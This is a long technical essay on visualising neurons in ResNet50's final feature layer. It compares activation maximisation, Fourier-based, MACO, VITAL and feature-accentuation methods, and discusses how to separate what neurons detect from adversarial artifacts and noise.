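# Visualising neurons in ResNet50's final feature layer, and telling what they detect from adversarial artifacts

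## What a neuron in the final feature layer is, and how an image can fool it

ResNet50 is an image classifier. Given a photograph, it computes a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object and predicts the kind with the highest score. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced it along with shallower and deeper networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Just before computing the scores, ResNet50 reduces the picture to 2,048 numbers. Each number is a neuron, and its value for a given picture is the neuron's activation. The scores are computed from these activations alone, so to explain why ResNet50 classified a picture as a school bus, it helps to know what its neurons detect.

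One way to find out what a neuron detects is feature visualisation, which means building an image that excites the neuron and looking at it. Its weakness is that many images that strongly excite a neuron show nothing a person would recognise, and others show something recognisable that has little to do with the activation.

### From pixels to class scores

The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. A first layer slides 64 small filters across the image, two pixels at a time, and produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values. Each map records how strongly one local pattern is present at each position. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which brings the maps down to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages. From stage to stage the maps shrink and their number grows: 256 maps of 56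 by 56, then 512 of 28 by 28, then 1,024 of 14 by 14, and at the end 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. (Each block holds three layers, which gives 48; the first layer and the last one bring the total to the 50 in the name.)

A block adds the output of its three layers to its own input and passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the design by He and colleagues, the ReLU comes after the addition, so every value in the last 2,048 maps is zero or positive. ResNet50 then averages each map over its 49 positions, and these 2,048 averages are the final feature layer.

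Averaging a map discards information about location. As an invented example, suppose a street scene gives one map the value 9.8 at four positions and zero at the other 45. The neuron's activation is 4 × 9.8 / 49 = 0.8. A map with 0.8 at all 49 positions gives the same activation, so the layers above receive the same value in both cases.

The step from neurons to class scores is linear. Writing a_j for the activation of neuron j, the score of class c is

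score_c = b_c + w_c1·a_1 + w_c2·a_2 + … + w_c2048·a_2048

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant b_c. A neuron therefore adds its weight times its activation to each score. If the neuron above has a weight of 0.5 for "school bus" and −0.2 for "fire engine", it adds 0.40 to one score and takes 0.16 from the other. That widens the gap between them by 0.56. ResNet50 turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one, so the neuron multiplies the odds of school bus against fire engine by e^0.56, or about 1.75.

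In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) use the same product to decide which neurons matter for a class. They average each neuron's activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, multiply the average by the neuron's weight for that class, and keep the five neurons with the largest results. With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, some shortlist of this kind is unavoidable.

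Researchers use the term "penultimate layer" for two different things. Singla and Feizi use it for the final feature layer, while Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use it for the class scores, which come one step later. Researchers visualise both, and the results are easy to mix up. A class score is best called a readout unit, to distinguish it from the neurons it sums.

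### Looking at photographs, and building images

The easiest way to study a neuron is to run the training photographs through the network, sort them by activation and look at the top few. This requires no synthesis, so every image is a real photograph. One can also look further down the list at pictures that activate the neuron moderately or hardly at all, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, count as a large advantage of the method.

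The photographs that activate a neuron most can also contain things it doesn't respond to. Singla and Feizi give the example of a neuron whose top images contain both a cougar and wires. A heatmap, which colours the places where the neuron's 7 by 7 map is high, covered both, because each cell of the map corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to separate a wire from the animal next to it. Altering the image to raise the activation made it clear that the neuron responds to the wires. Their ResNet50's training included adversarially perturbed images, which makes such alterations easier to interpret. In another of their examples, the heatmap was enough to show that a neuron responds to ground rather than water or sky.

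Synthesis promises to separate the two. An image built to excite the neuron has no reason to include a cougar if only the wires count. Activation maximisation is the basic procedure: change an image step by step so that the activation of a chosen neuron rises. Zhu and Cangelosi credit it to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. With x for the image, a_j(x) for the activation and η for a small step size, each step is

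x ← x + η · ∂a_j(x)/∂x

The gradient ∂a_j/∂x has 150,528 entries, one per colour value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation changes as that value increases. The update moves every value at once in the direction that raises the activation. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat this for 1,000 steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Training a network uses the same method, but changes the weights instead of the image.

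The starting image can be random noise or a real photograph. The climb stops at any local peak, so it may not reach the highest possible activation. It can also fail to start, because the gradient is zero when the ReLU has set all 49 positions of the map to zero and a slight change to the image leaves them there.

### Why the climb ends in noise

According to Olah and colleagues, optimisation on its own usually produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, in which values jump sharply from one pixel to the next. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier make an error.

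Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how changes too small to see can have such large effects. Their argument needs only a linear function and a large number of inputs. Near a given image, a neuron's activation is approximately linear in the pixel values:

a_j(x + δ) ≈ a_j(x) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_n·δ_n

Here g is the gradient and δ is the change to the image. If no input value may change by more than ε, the activation rises most when each value changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the activation rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the gradient's entries and n is the number of inputs. The limit ε determines how visible the change is, and for the same ε the rise in activation grows in proportion to n.

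For a 224 by 224 image, n is 150,528. Take an invented gradient in which every entry has size 0.01, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and move each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The activation rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The street scene earlier had an activation of 0.8. At a weight of 0.5, this one neuron would now add almost 3 extra points to the score for "school bus", even though the picture looks the same as before.

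Now make changes of the same size but choose each direction by tossing a coin. The terms mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

which is smaller by a factor of √n, here about 388. This is why a network can seem perfectly steady on photographs. Grain and compression errors are, as far as the neuron is concerned, close to coin tosses. Gradient ascent takes the one combination of signs in which nothing cancels.

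The invented gradient only shows how the sum scales. Real gradients are uneven, and they change as the image changes, because ReLUs switch on and off. The argument therefore applies only if real networks are close enough to linear, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested directly. They took the gradient of the classification error once, kept only the signs, and added the result to the image. A change of 0.007 per value switched the label GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave an image from "panda" (57.7% confidence) to "gibbon" (99.3%). On handwritten digits, the same single step, with much larger changes that still left the digits readable, made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images. A network they trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. This fits the arithmetic, because training on random signs does little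 to prepare a network for signs aligned with the gradient.

The panda experiment becomes activation maximisation from a photograph if it increases a neuron's activation instead of the classification error, and takes many steps instead of one. The method favours changes that raise the activation most per unit of pixel change. Painting a wire into a picture takes large, coordinated changes to a few pixels, while nudging all 150,528 values in the image barely alters it.

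It is less well understood why the nudges look like high-frequency noise, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect layers that skip or pool pixels, because these create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back to the image. ResNet50 has many such layers, which halve its resolution five times, from 224 to 7. The common remedy is an image prior, which is any constraint that keeps the synthesised image close to natural ones, from a penalty on roughness to a full generative model.

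### Patterns that people do not see

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not whether their direction has any meaning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it often does.

They call any function from images to numbers a feature. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it goes with the label on average:

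E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this survives the worst change δ that an adversary may make to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images, but a tiny adversarial change to the image can reverse that prediction. Under these definitions, a deep network's features are the activations of the layer that feeds its linear classifier. In ResNet50, these are the activations of the 2,048 neurons discussed here.

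In their main experiment, they perturbed a picture of a dog slightly, until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", and then kept "cat" as its label. They did the same across the whole training set, so that every label looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on the result. They then tested this network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the false labels were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The faint patterns added to the dog pictures must therefore have carried real information about cats.

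One possible objection is that the perturbations made the images look slightly like cats. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the true label determines the false one, so that, for example, every dog image is labelled as a cat. A network that relied on visible evidence would then label dogs in the test set as cats. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, still far above what such a network could score.

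They also changed one image until all its activations in the final feature layer approximated those of a second, unrelated image. With a standard network, the result tended to still look like the first image, so a picture that looks like a truck can have nearly the same activations as a picture of a frog.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this explanation does not cover every adversarial example. He built perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still classify the image correctly. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and transferred to a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from the standard method transferred 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, so they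 carried nothing that a new network could use. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result in their reply, as they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, not that every adversarial example consists of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that such features are useful in general, arguing that really useful features should support good representations by themselves. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs".

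The standard adversarial attack follows the gradient, which in Nakkiran's account mixes a component that is meaningful in the data with one that is not. Visualising a neuron by activation maximisation also follows the gradient, so we should expect both components in the resulting images. We can't separate them by eye because, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) observes, non-robust features look like noise when isolated. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an image prior that removes the faint patterns makes the picture prettier but hides part of what the network uses.

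That may be true of some neurons and false of others, because the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. A neuron might respond to wires and also, by accident of training, to a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. It predicts its label well, but a small perturbation can ruin that prediction, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its response to the faint pattern carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such combinations, but reply that networks trained on such features could not have done well in their experiments. This is a fair reply about datasets, but it leaves open what any single neuron is like. Nakkiran goes further and points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. So two neurons could respond identically to every photograph ever taken and still yield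 quite different pictures under activation maximisation.

### What counts as fooling a neuron

Whether an image "fools" a neuron depends on the standard. If a neuron detects whatever raises its activation, no image can fool it. That standard is consistent, but it makes any image of static that activates the neuron a correct example of what the neuron detects. Ilyas and colleagues give good reason not to count every change invisible to people as a trick, because some invisible patterns occur in photographs and help the classifier.

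The neuron's response to natural images is a better standard. Most people who ask what a neuron detects want to know how the network treats photographs, and we can check an answer against photographs. By this standard, an adversarial artifact is a change to an image that moves a neuron's activation without adding or removing what the neuron responds to in natural images. The accidental pattern in the wire neuron is an example. Semantic variation is a difference between images that people can recognise and that also governs the neuron's response to natural images. Adding or removing the wires is therefore semantic variation, but adding the cougar is not, because the cougar is recognisable but does not govern that response.

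A faint pattern may fit neither definition. If it occurs in photographs and drives the neuron there, it is not an artifact, but if people cannot recognise it, it is not a semantic variation either. To establish such a case, one would have to measure the pattern in unaltered photographs and show that the neuron's activation rises and falls with it. Finding the pattern in a synthesised image would prove little. Testing against photographs also does not show how the neuron behaves under attack, or on images unlike the photographs used.

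Suspect images differ in how badly they can mislead. Plain noise is the least dangerous, because anyone who looks at static knows they have learned nothing from it. Visible but unnatural patterns are harder to judge. A swirl of fur with no animal attached may fairly show what a neuron responds to in photographs of dogs, or it may contain things that do not belong. For example, Olah and colleagues found that unrelated eyes could appear when they pushed several images for the same neuron to differ from one another. The worst case is a realistic picture whose activation comes from changes nobody notices. It can begin as a photograph, like the panda, or come from a strong image prior such as a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. If the picture shows a dog and the activation is high, the person looking at it is fooled too, and naturally concludes that the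 neuron detects dogs. Olah and colleagues warn that with priors learned from data, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

An odd-looking image can also accurately show what a neuron detects. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Someone who had seen only the cats might mistake a synthesised car for an artifact, even though photographs of cars also excite the neuron.

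## Optimising pixels in a standard ResNet50

Gradient ascent on a standard ResNet50 ends in noise because it can change each of the 150,528 colour values independently. To avoid this without switching networks or using an image generator, researchers have to restrict those changes. They can slow the growth of fine detail, cap it at the level found in photographs, or require the image to activate the network's layers the way photographs do. They can also start from a photograph and stay close to it.

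### Slowing down fine detail

The recipe in *Feature Visualization*, which later work treats as the baseline, begins with a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, with coarse waves for broad patches of light and fine waves for texture. The Fourier transform, written F, turns the pixel values into one complex number per wave. The magnitude of that number is the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the wave's position. The recipe optimises a set of numbers z instead of the pixels, and the image follows as

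x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where ⊙ multiplies each number in z by its own weight in w, and finer waves have smaller weights. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, so a pattern ten times finer gets a weight about ten times smaller. Under plain gradient ascent this weight counts twice, once when the gradient passes back from the pixels to z and once when the new z becomes an image. For the same gradient, the fine pattern then grows about a hundred times more slowly. (The recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes, so in practice the handicap is closer to ten.)

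Colour is handled similarly. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel mostly rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measure this correlation in the training set and optimise in coordinates that remove it, which makes brightness easier to change than colour.

The method also moves the image randomly. At each of 2,560 steps, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding before computing the gradient. A change to the image therefore has to raise the activation across many small movements. Shifting works against patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. For example, a checkerboard that repeats every two pixels turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so it tends to lose at the next offset whatever activation it gained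 at the first. Resizing and rotation work against patterns that raise the activation only at one size or angle, and the padding prevents artifacts at the edges.

Smoothness penalties are older and blunter. The most common one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ |x_(i+1, j) − x_(i, j)| + |x_(i, j+1) − x_(i, j)|

and the optimiser maximises the activation minus some multiple of this sum. That suppresses pixel-level noise directly, but it also penalises real edges. A neuron that responds to wires would suffer badly, since a wire is little more than two edges close together. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs while sparing strong edges, does slightly better.

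A clean image from this recipe is weaker evidence than it seems. The change of coordinates alters how fast the optimiser moves in each direction, and so which local peak it reaches, but not which images excite the neuron most. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it keeps the optimiser away from noisy images or only gets it to the same result sooner. With all other constraints off, the images had fewer high-frequency patterns, but they kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the optimisation had not finished.

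The larger problem is that an adversarial artifact can also be coarse, such as a broad, faint tint. If we discard the finest 99% of the waves and keep 1,505 numbers, then in the linear approximation a change aligned with the gradient still has √1,505, or about 39, times the effect of a random change of the same size, down from 388 times. Removing high frequencies therefore weakens the mechanism, but it also removes the noise that a viewer could have recognised as a warning sign.

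The Fourier recipe doesn't reliably remove the noise on deep networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to build ten images per ImageNet class on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that the weights w stop working once a network is deep enough.

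In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) maximised each of ResNet50's 1,000 class scores using the Fourier coordinates, with random crops and added noise in place of the original movements. ResNet50 assigned only 21.30% of the resulting images to their target class. This is possible because the objective does not penalise high scores for the other 999 classes, and a repeated texture can raise several scores at once.

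### Fixing the magnitudes

MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, turns the preference for natural frequencies into a hard constraint. It averages the magnitude of every wave over a large set of photographs, once, and never changes those magnitudes again. The optimiser controls only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)) ) ) ], with r = E over photographs of |F(x)|

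Here a is the activation or class score to maximise, φ contains the phases and r the fixed magnitudes, and E_τ averages over random transformations τ. MACO needs only two transformations, which add uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each value and crop the image to a region covering about 25% of it on average. The motivation for fixing the magnitudes comes from experiments on human vision in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Moving a wave's crests moves the edges in the image, whereas changing its strength mostly affects contrast.

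A natural spectrum does not make an image natural, however. The linear argument about adversarial examples applies to phases as well. Write r_k and φ_k for the magnitude and phase of wave k in the image, and G_k and γ_k for those of the same wave in the gradient. In the linear approximation, the image's effect on the activation is, up to a constant factor,

Σ r_k · G_k · cos(φ_k − γ_k)

With random phases, the cosines average to zero. If the optimiser sets each φ_k equal to γ_k, every cosine is 1 and nothing cancels, just as when every pixel moves in the direction of its gradient's sign. MACO limits how much each wave can contribute, because r_k is small for fine waves, but it doesn't stop the phases from aligning.

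Fel and colleagues introduced three measures to compare methods, and they apply all three to class scores, not to neurons. Plausibility is the distance from a synthesised image to photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares whole sets of images. A separate network, Inception v3, computes features for the synthesised images and for photographs of the same class, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets of features:

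FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Again, lower is better. Transferability is the share of images that other trained classifiers assign to the intended class.

The ResNet in these tests is ResNet50V2, a revised design that places the ReLU before each convolution. On 500 images, one per class, the plausibility score was 1,248 for MACO, 1,837 for the Fourier recipe and 1,933 for optimisation of raw pixels. The FIDs were much closer, at 312.66, 318.15 and 346.41, so by that measure MACO hardly improved on the Fourier recipe. The largest difference was in transfer, where six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's images but only 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. VGG16, for instance, recognised 90% of MACO's images and 20% of the Fourier ones.

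MACO's fixed magnitudes seem to help in combination with random transformations but do little alone, which is roughly what the sum over phases would lead us to expect. In a further experiment on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one at a time. Without crops and noise, the images reached a class score of 11.7, close to the 12.4 that the Fourier recipe reached without its own random movements. Their FID was slightly worse than that of the Fourier images, at 324.5 against 312.5. Restoring the crops and noise made MACO's images more natural, lowering the FID to 208.1, but also cut the class score by more than half, to 5.05. Restoring the Fourier recipe's random movements only lowered its FID to 259.0.

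When Görgün and colleagues tested MACO on a standard ResNet50, the network assigned 29.43% of the images to the intended class at 224 by 224 pixels, and 2.10% at 1,024 by 1,024. This is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' result, in which a network recognised 90% of the images even though they were built for a different network. MACO's success on ResNet50 evidently depends on the set-up, but the tests differ in the version of ResNet50, the image size and the optimiser, and neither group isolated which of these matters.

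Transfer is a useful but limited test for artifacts. It can expose patterns peculiar to one network, such as Nakkiran's specially built perturbations, but not patterns that many networks learn from the same data, which is why ordinary adversarial perturbations often transfer. Transfer also has no obvious equivalent for neurons. Every ImageNet classifier has a score for "school bus", but there is no reason to think that VGG16 has a counterpart to neuron 1,524 of ResNet50's final feature layer.

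Fel and colleagues therefore also tested the images on people. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which would more strongly activate a given class unit in ResNet50, VGG16 or a vision transformer. The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 to 2.5 times as high with MACO's images as with no images, while the Fourier images gave no significant advantage. They warn that a more realistic image can be a worse explanation, since an image that reveals a spurious feature may have to depart from the spectrum of photographs.

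### Matching the features of photographs

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues look for an image whose activations in several of the network's layers have the same distribution as those of 50 real reference images, rather than an image that maximises the activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs from that class. For a hidden neuron, they cut the training photographs into patches, enlarge the patches, and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, taking at most one from each photograph.

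To compare distributions, they sort. Imagine a map with only four positions. Two references give it the values (0, 8, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 4, 2). Sorted from low to high, these are (0, 0, 2, 8) and (0, 2, 4, 6), and averaging them gives the target (0, 1, 3, 7). Suppose that the map of the synthesised image is (5, 6, 4, 7). Its lowest value, 4, should become 0, then 5 should become 1, 6 should become 3, and 7 is already right. The loss is the mean squared difference:

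(4² + 3² + 4² + 0²) / 4 = 10.25

The loss's gradient lowers the activations at three positions and leaves the strongest one unchanged. Activation maximisation would leave all four high, which is how images come to repeat the same motif everywhere. Because sorting discards positions, the motif can appear anywhere in the image. VITAL sums this loss over all the maps in the chosen layers and adds small penalties for roughness and large pixel values.

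For a hidden neuron, matching everything in the references would be a mistake, because much of their content doesn't affect the neuron. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply every activation by a relevance score before matching. In their example of a neuron that detects ears, one map in an earlier block was active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first contributed to the neuron's activation. The relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the neuron's activation and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it.

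They tested class images on ResNet50, using three random starts for each of the 1,000 classes. They evaluated the images with ResNet50 itself and with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. The comparison included DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises a class score and also uses statistics of the network's features.

| Images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | FID in ResNet50's final feature layer (lower is better) | CLIP picks it | In CLIP's top five |
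|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 18.27% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 29.73% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 92.56% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 92.23% |

DeepInversion's results show that a network's own classification is poor evidence that an image is recognisable. ResNet50 classified all of DeepInversion's images correctly, and their features were closer to those of photographs than VITAL's were, yet CLIP recognised fewer than a third. When DeepInversion built one image at a time instead of 64 together, CLIP recognised 4.73%, while ResNet50 still classified them all correctly. Görgün and colleagues also plotted features from the final layer for five dog breeds. DeepInversion's images fell among the photographs of the correct breed, although it was hard to see a dog in them.

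VITAL's own scores on ResNet50 deserve the same suspicion, because they follow almost directly from its objective. One of the layers it matches is the last set of 2,048 maps. If each map has the same sorted values as the average of the references, it also has the same mean, which is the neuron's activation. All 2,048 activations then equal the references' averages, and because a class score is linear in the activations, it also equals the references' average. An accuracy near 100% therefore shows that the optimisation worked. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is also in line with their objective. The CLIP result is more informative because CLIP had no part in making the images. On that measure, VITAL comes within three points of real photographs.

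They also ran two studies with people. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well class images fitted the class name and how well images of hidden neurons fitted the patches that activate those neurons most. They then described class images in their own words. In both rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many high scores as the other methods. The descriptions of its images were also closer to the true class name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher as measured by a text model. The class results are good evidence that the images are recognisable. The hidden-neuron ratings are less informative, because they come close to measuring whether VITAL's images look like the references that VITAL matched.

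The second study, with 42 participants, avoids that problem by using the task with partly covered photographs. For nine hidden neurons of ResNet50, participants chose correctly 95.24% of the time with VITAL's images, 88.89% with MACO's and 87.30% with Fourier images. The study had no control group without visualisations, and such a group might have done well. In their own pilot, Fel and colleagues found that people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because the answer could be inferred from the covered areas. Fel and colleagues changed the task as a result. The differences between VITAL and the other methods may be real, but the percentages are weak evidence of how much participants learned from the images.

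There is less evidence for neurons than for classes. Görgün and colleagues visualised the three most relevant neurons in the final feature layer for each of three classes. The zebra neurons showed stripes and coat texture. The neurons for a breed of dog showed legs, ears and fur of particular colours. The pineapple neurons showed piles of fruit, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting because many training photographs of pineapples look like that. They chose these labels themselves by looking at the pictures.

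Görgün and colleagues also ran a numerical test on 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50. They compared each neuron's activation on synthesised images with its activation on the 50 photographs that excite it most. One summary, the AUC, is the probability that a random synthesised image excites the neuron more than a random one of those photographs. It was 0.31 for the Fourier recipe, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. The Fourier recipe and MACO, which try to maximise the activation, usually excited the neurons less than the photographs did, so they probably left out some of what these neurons respond to. VITAL roughly matched the photographs, as one would hope of a method that copies the features of similar patches. But the test can't detect artifacts, because even images of pure noise would score 1 if they excited the neuron more than the photographs do.

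### The neuron or its references

Görgün and colleagues avoid image generators because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the generator. Reference images raise the same problem, because a picture shaped by 50 photographs may reflect those photographs rather than what the neuron detects.

For class scores, I think the objection simply succeeds.

VITAL's loss compares activations inside ResNet50 and never computes the class score, so it doesn't depend on the weights that connect the final feature layer to the scores. Shuffling those weights among the classes would not change VITAL's picture of a tiger. The picture shows how ResNet50's layers encode photographs of tigers rather than what raises the tiger score.

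Görgün and colleagues tried a version for classes that includes relevance and therefore depends on those weights. Its picture of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, kept the cap and the colour of its spores but lost the stem. They describe a trade-off in which including relevance makes the picture more faithful to the network but harder for people to understand.

Their experiments with the references also support the objection, although they present the results as signs of stability. When they contaminated the references for a class with 5, 10 or 20 images from outside it, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.62% to 61.03%, 56.20% and 47.30% respectively. ResNet50's accuracy stayed above 99.8% throughout, so it did not reflect how the pictures changed with the references. When the references were random images, chosen without regard to class or activation, the pictures lost coherence altogether.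 The number of references mattered less. With only five, CLIP still recognised 57.60% of the pictures, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 50.

The case is less clear for a hidden neuron, because the neuron both selects the patches and determines the relevance scores. Selection alone tells us nothing we couldn't learn by looking at the 50 patches ourselves. If most of them contain both a cougar and wires, the target will include features of both. Only the relevance scores could remove the cougar, so whether the method shows what the neuron detects depends on how accurate those scores are. The example of the ears suggests that the scores can separate a feature from its background, but it is a single example, and the contamination experiments concern class images without relevance scores.

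A better test would keep the 50 patches fixed but take the relevance scores from a different neuron. If the picture barely changed, it would be showing the patches rather than what the neuron detects. One could also paste an irrelevant object into every patch, check that the neuron's activation stays the same, and see whether the object appears in the resulting picture. Görgün and colleagues cluster a neuron's patches and build a separate picture for each cluster, but this addresses whether the neuron responds to several things, not how much the reference patches influence the picture.

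### Starting from a photograph

Feature accentuation uses one natural image instead of 50, and uses it as a starting point. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, take a photograph x₀ and maximise

a(τ(x)) − λ · ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

The first term is the activation of the chosen neuron or class unit. The second keeps the edited image x close to the photograph, as measured by f, the activations in an early layer, and λ sets how strictly. Both images get the same random crop τ so that they stay aligned. The edited image is again written in Fourier coordinates.

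The choice of an early layer matters. Take one plain grey image with every value at 0.50, another at 0.52, and a third with stripes that alternate between the two. In pixel distance, the striped image is closer to each plain one than they are to each other, because it differs from each in only half the pixels. A penalty on pixel distance therefore does little to discourage faint patterns across the whole image, which are what adversarial perturbations consist of. Early layers contain edge detectors, which respond to the stripes but not to a uniform change of shade. When Hamblin and colleagues penalised pixel distance, faint patterns spread over the background. When they penalised distance in the early layer instead, the changes gathered on the relevant objects, while using a late layer filled the image with distortions.

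An image optimised from noise gives a general picture of what a neuron detects, while accentuation, which starts from a photograph, suggests what the neuron responds to in that particular image. This helps explain a network's mistakes. In one example, a network had labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and exaggerating the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. Starting from different photographs also brings out different things that excite the same neuron. The optimiser begins among activations that a real photograph produced, and Hamblin and colleagues report that it stays near them, with the edited images processed much like natural ones.

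Their other checks are modest. In one, 298 participants had to pick which of two image patches would excite a unit, for 50 units from a middle layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing the photograph that excites the unit most, and 50.3% with no help. Hamblin and colleagues report the advantage over photographs as significant (p = 0.021), which is odd because the standard errors they list are about five points each. They also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The edits first drifted towards seemingly random targets and then stopped, so the method depends on what the network has learned. Nearly all of this work is on InceptionV1, and the examples for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, cover only class scores.

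Starting from a photograph can also mislead. Hamblin and colleagues took a picture of an iguana and accentuated the classes that it excites least. The method added parts of a school bus, although the network had found nothing like one in the original. Conversely, an image that already excites the neuron as much as it can will not change, however much of the feature it contains. An edit shows what would raise the activation further, which may not be what produced it. To correct for this, Hamblin and colleagues mask the edited image with a heatmap of the regions that excited the unit in the original photograph, scaled against many other photographs so that a weak response stays faint. This removes the school bus if the heatmap is accurate.

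## The feature attack on an adversarially trained ResNet50

One can also change the network instead of restricting the image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that plain gradient ascent no longer ends in noise after adversarial training. They trained a ResNet50 on perturbed images and raised the activations of neurons in its final feature layer, without smoothing, random movements or an image generator. The resulting images contained things people could recognise. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) call this procedure a feature attack in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, and Singla and Feizi later used it in a study of more than a thousand neuron-class pairs.

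### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the classification error, or loss, L small on average over the training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst image near each training image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

δ is a change to the image, and ‖δ‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The radius ε is the maximum length allowed. Engstrom and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by starting from a random perturbation of the image and taking seven gradient steps of length 0.5 that raise the loss, with ε = 3. They then update the weights using the perturbed images.

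With colour values from 0 to 1, a radius of 3 lets the adversary change all 150,528 values by 0.0077 each, or about two of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice. The adversary could instead turn three black pixels white. Painting a wire across the picture takes a much larger change. A wire two pixels wide and 224 long covers 448 pixels, or 1,344 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a total change of length about 18, six times the radius.

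This difference suggests why a neuron's gradient becomes visible to people. If a class score depends on a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the adversary can sharply raise the loss by reversing the pattern within the radius, so training reduces the dependence. The adversary can't add or remove a wire, so a response to wires is much safer to keep. The remaining gradient should then lie mostly along changes that people can see.

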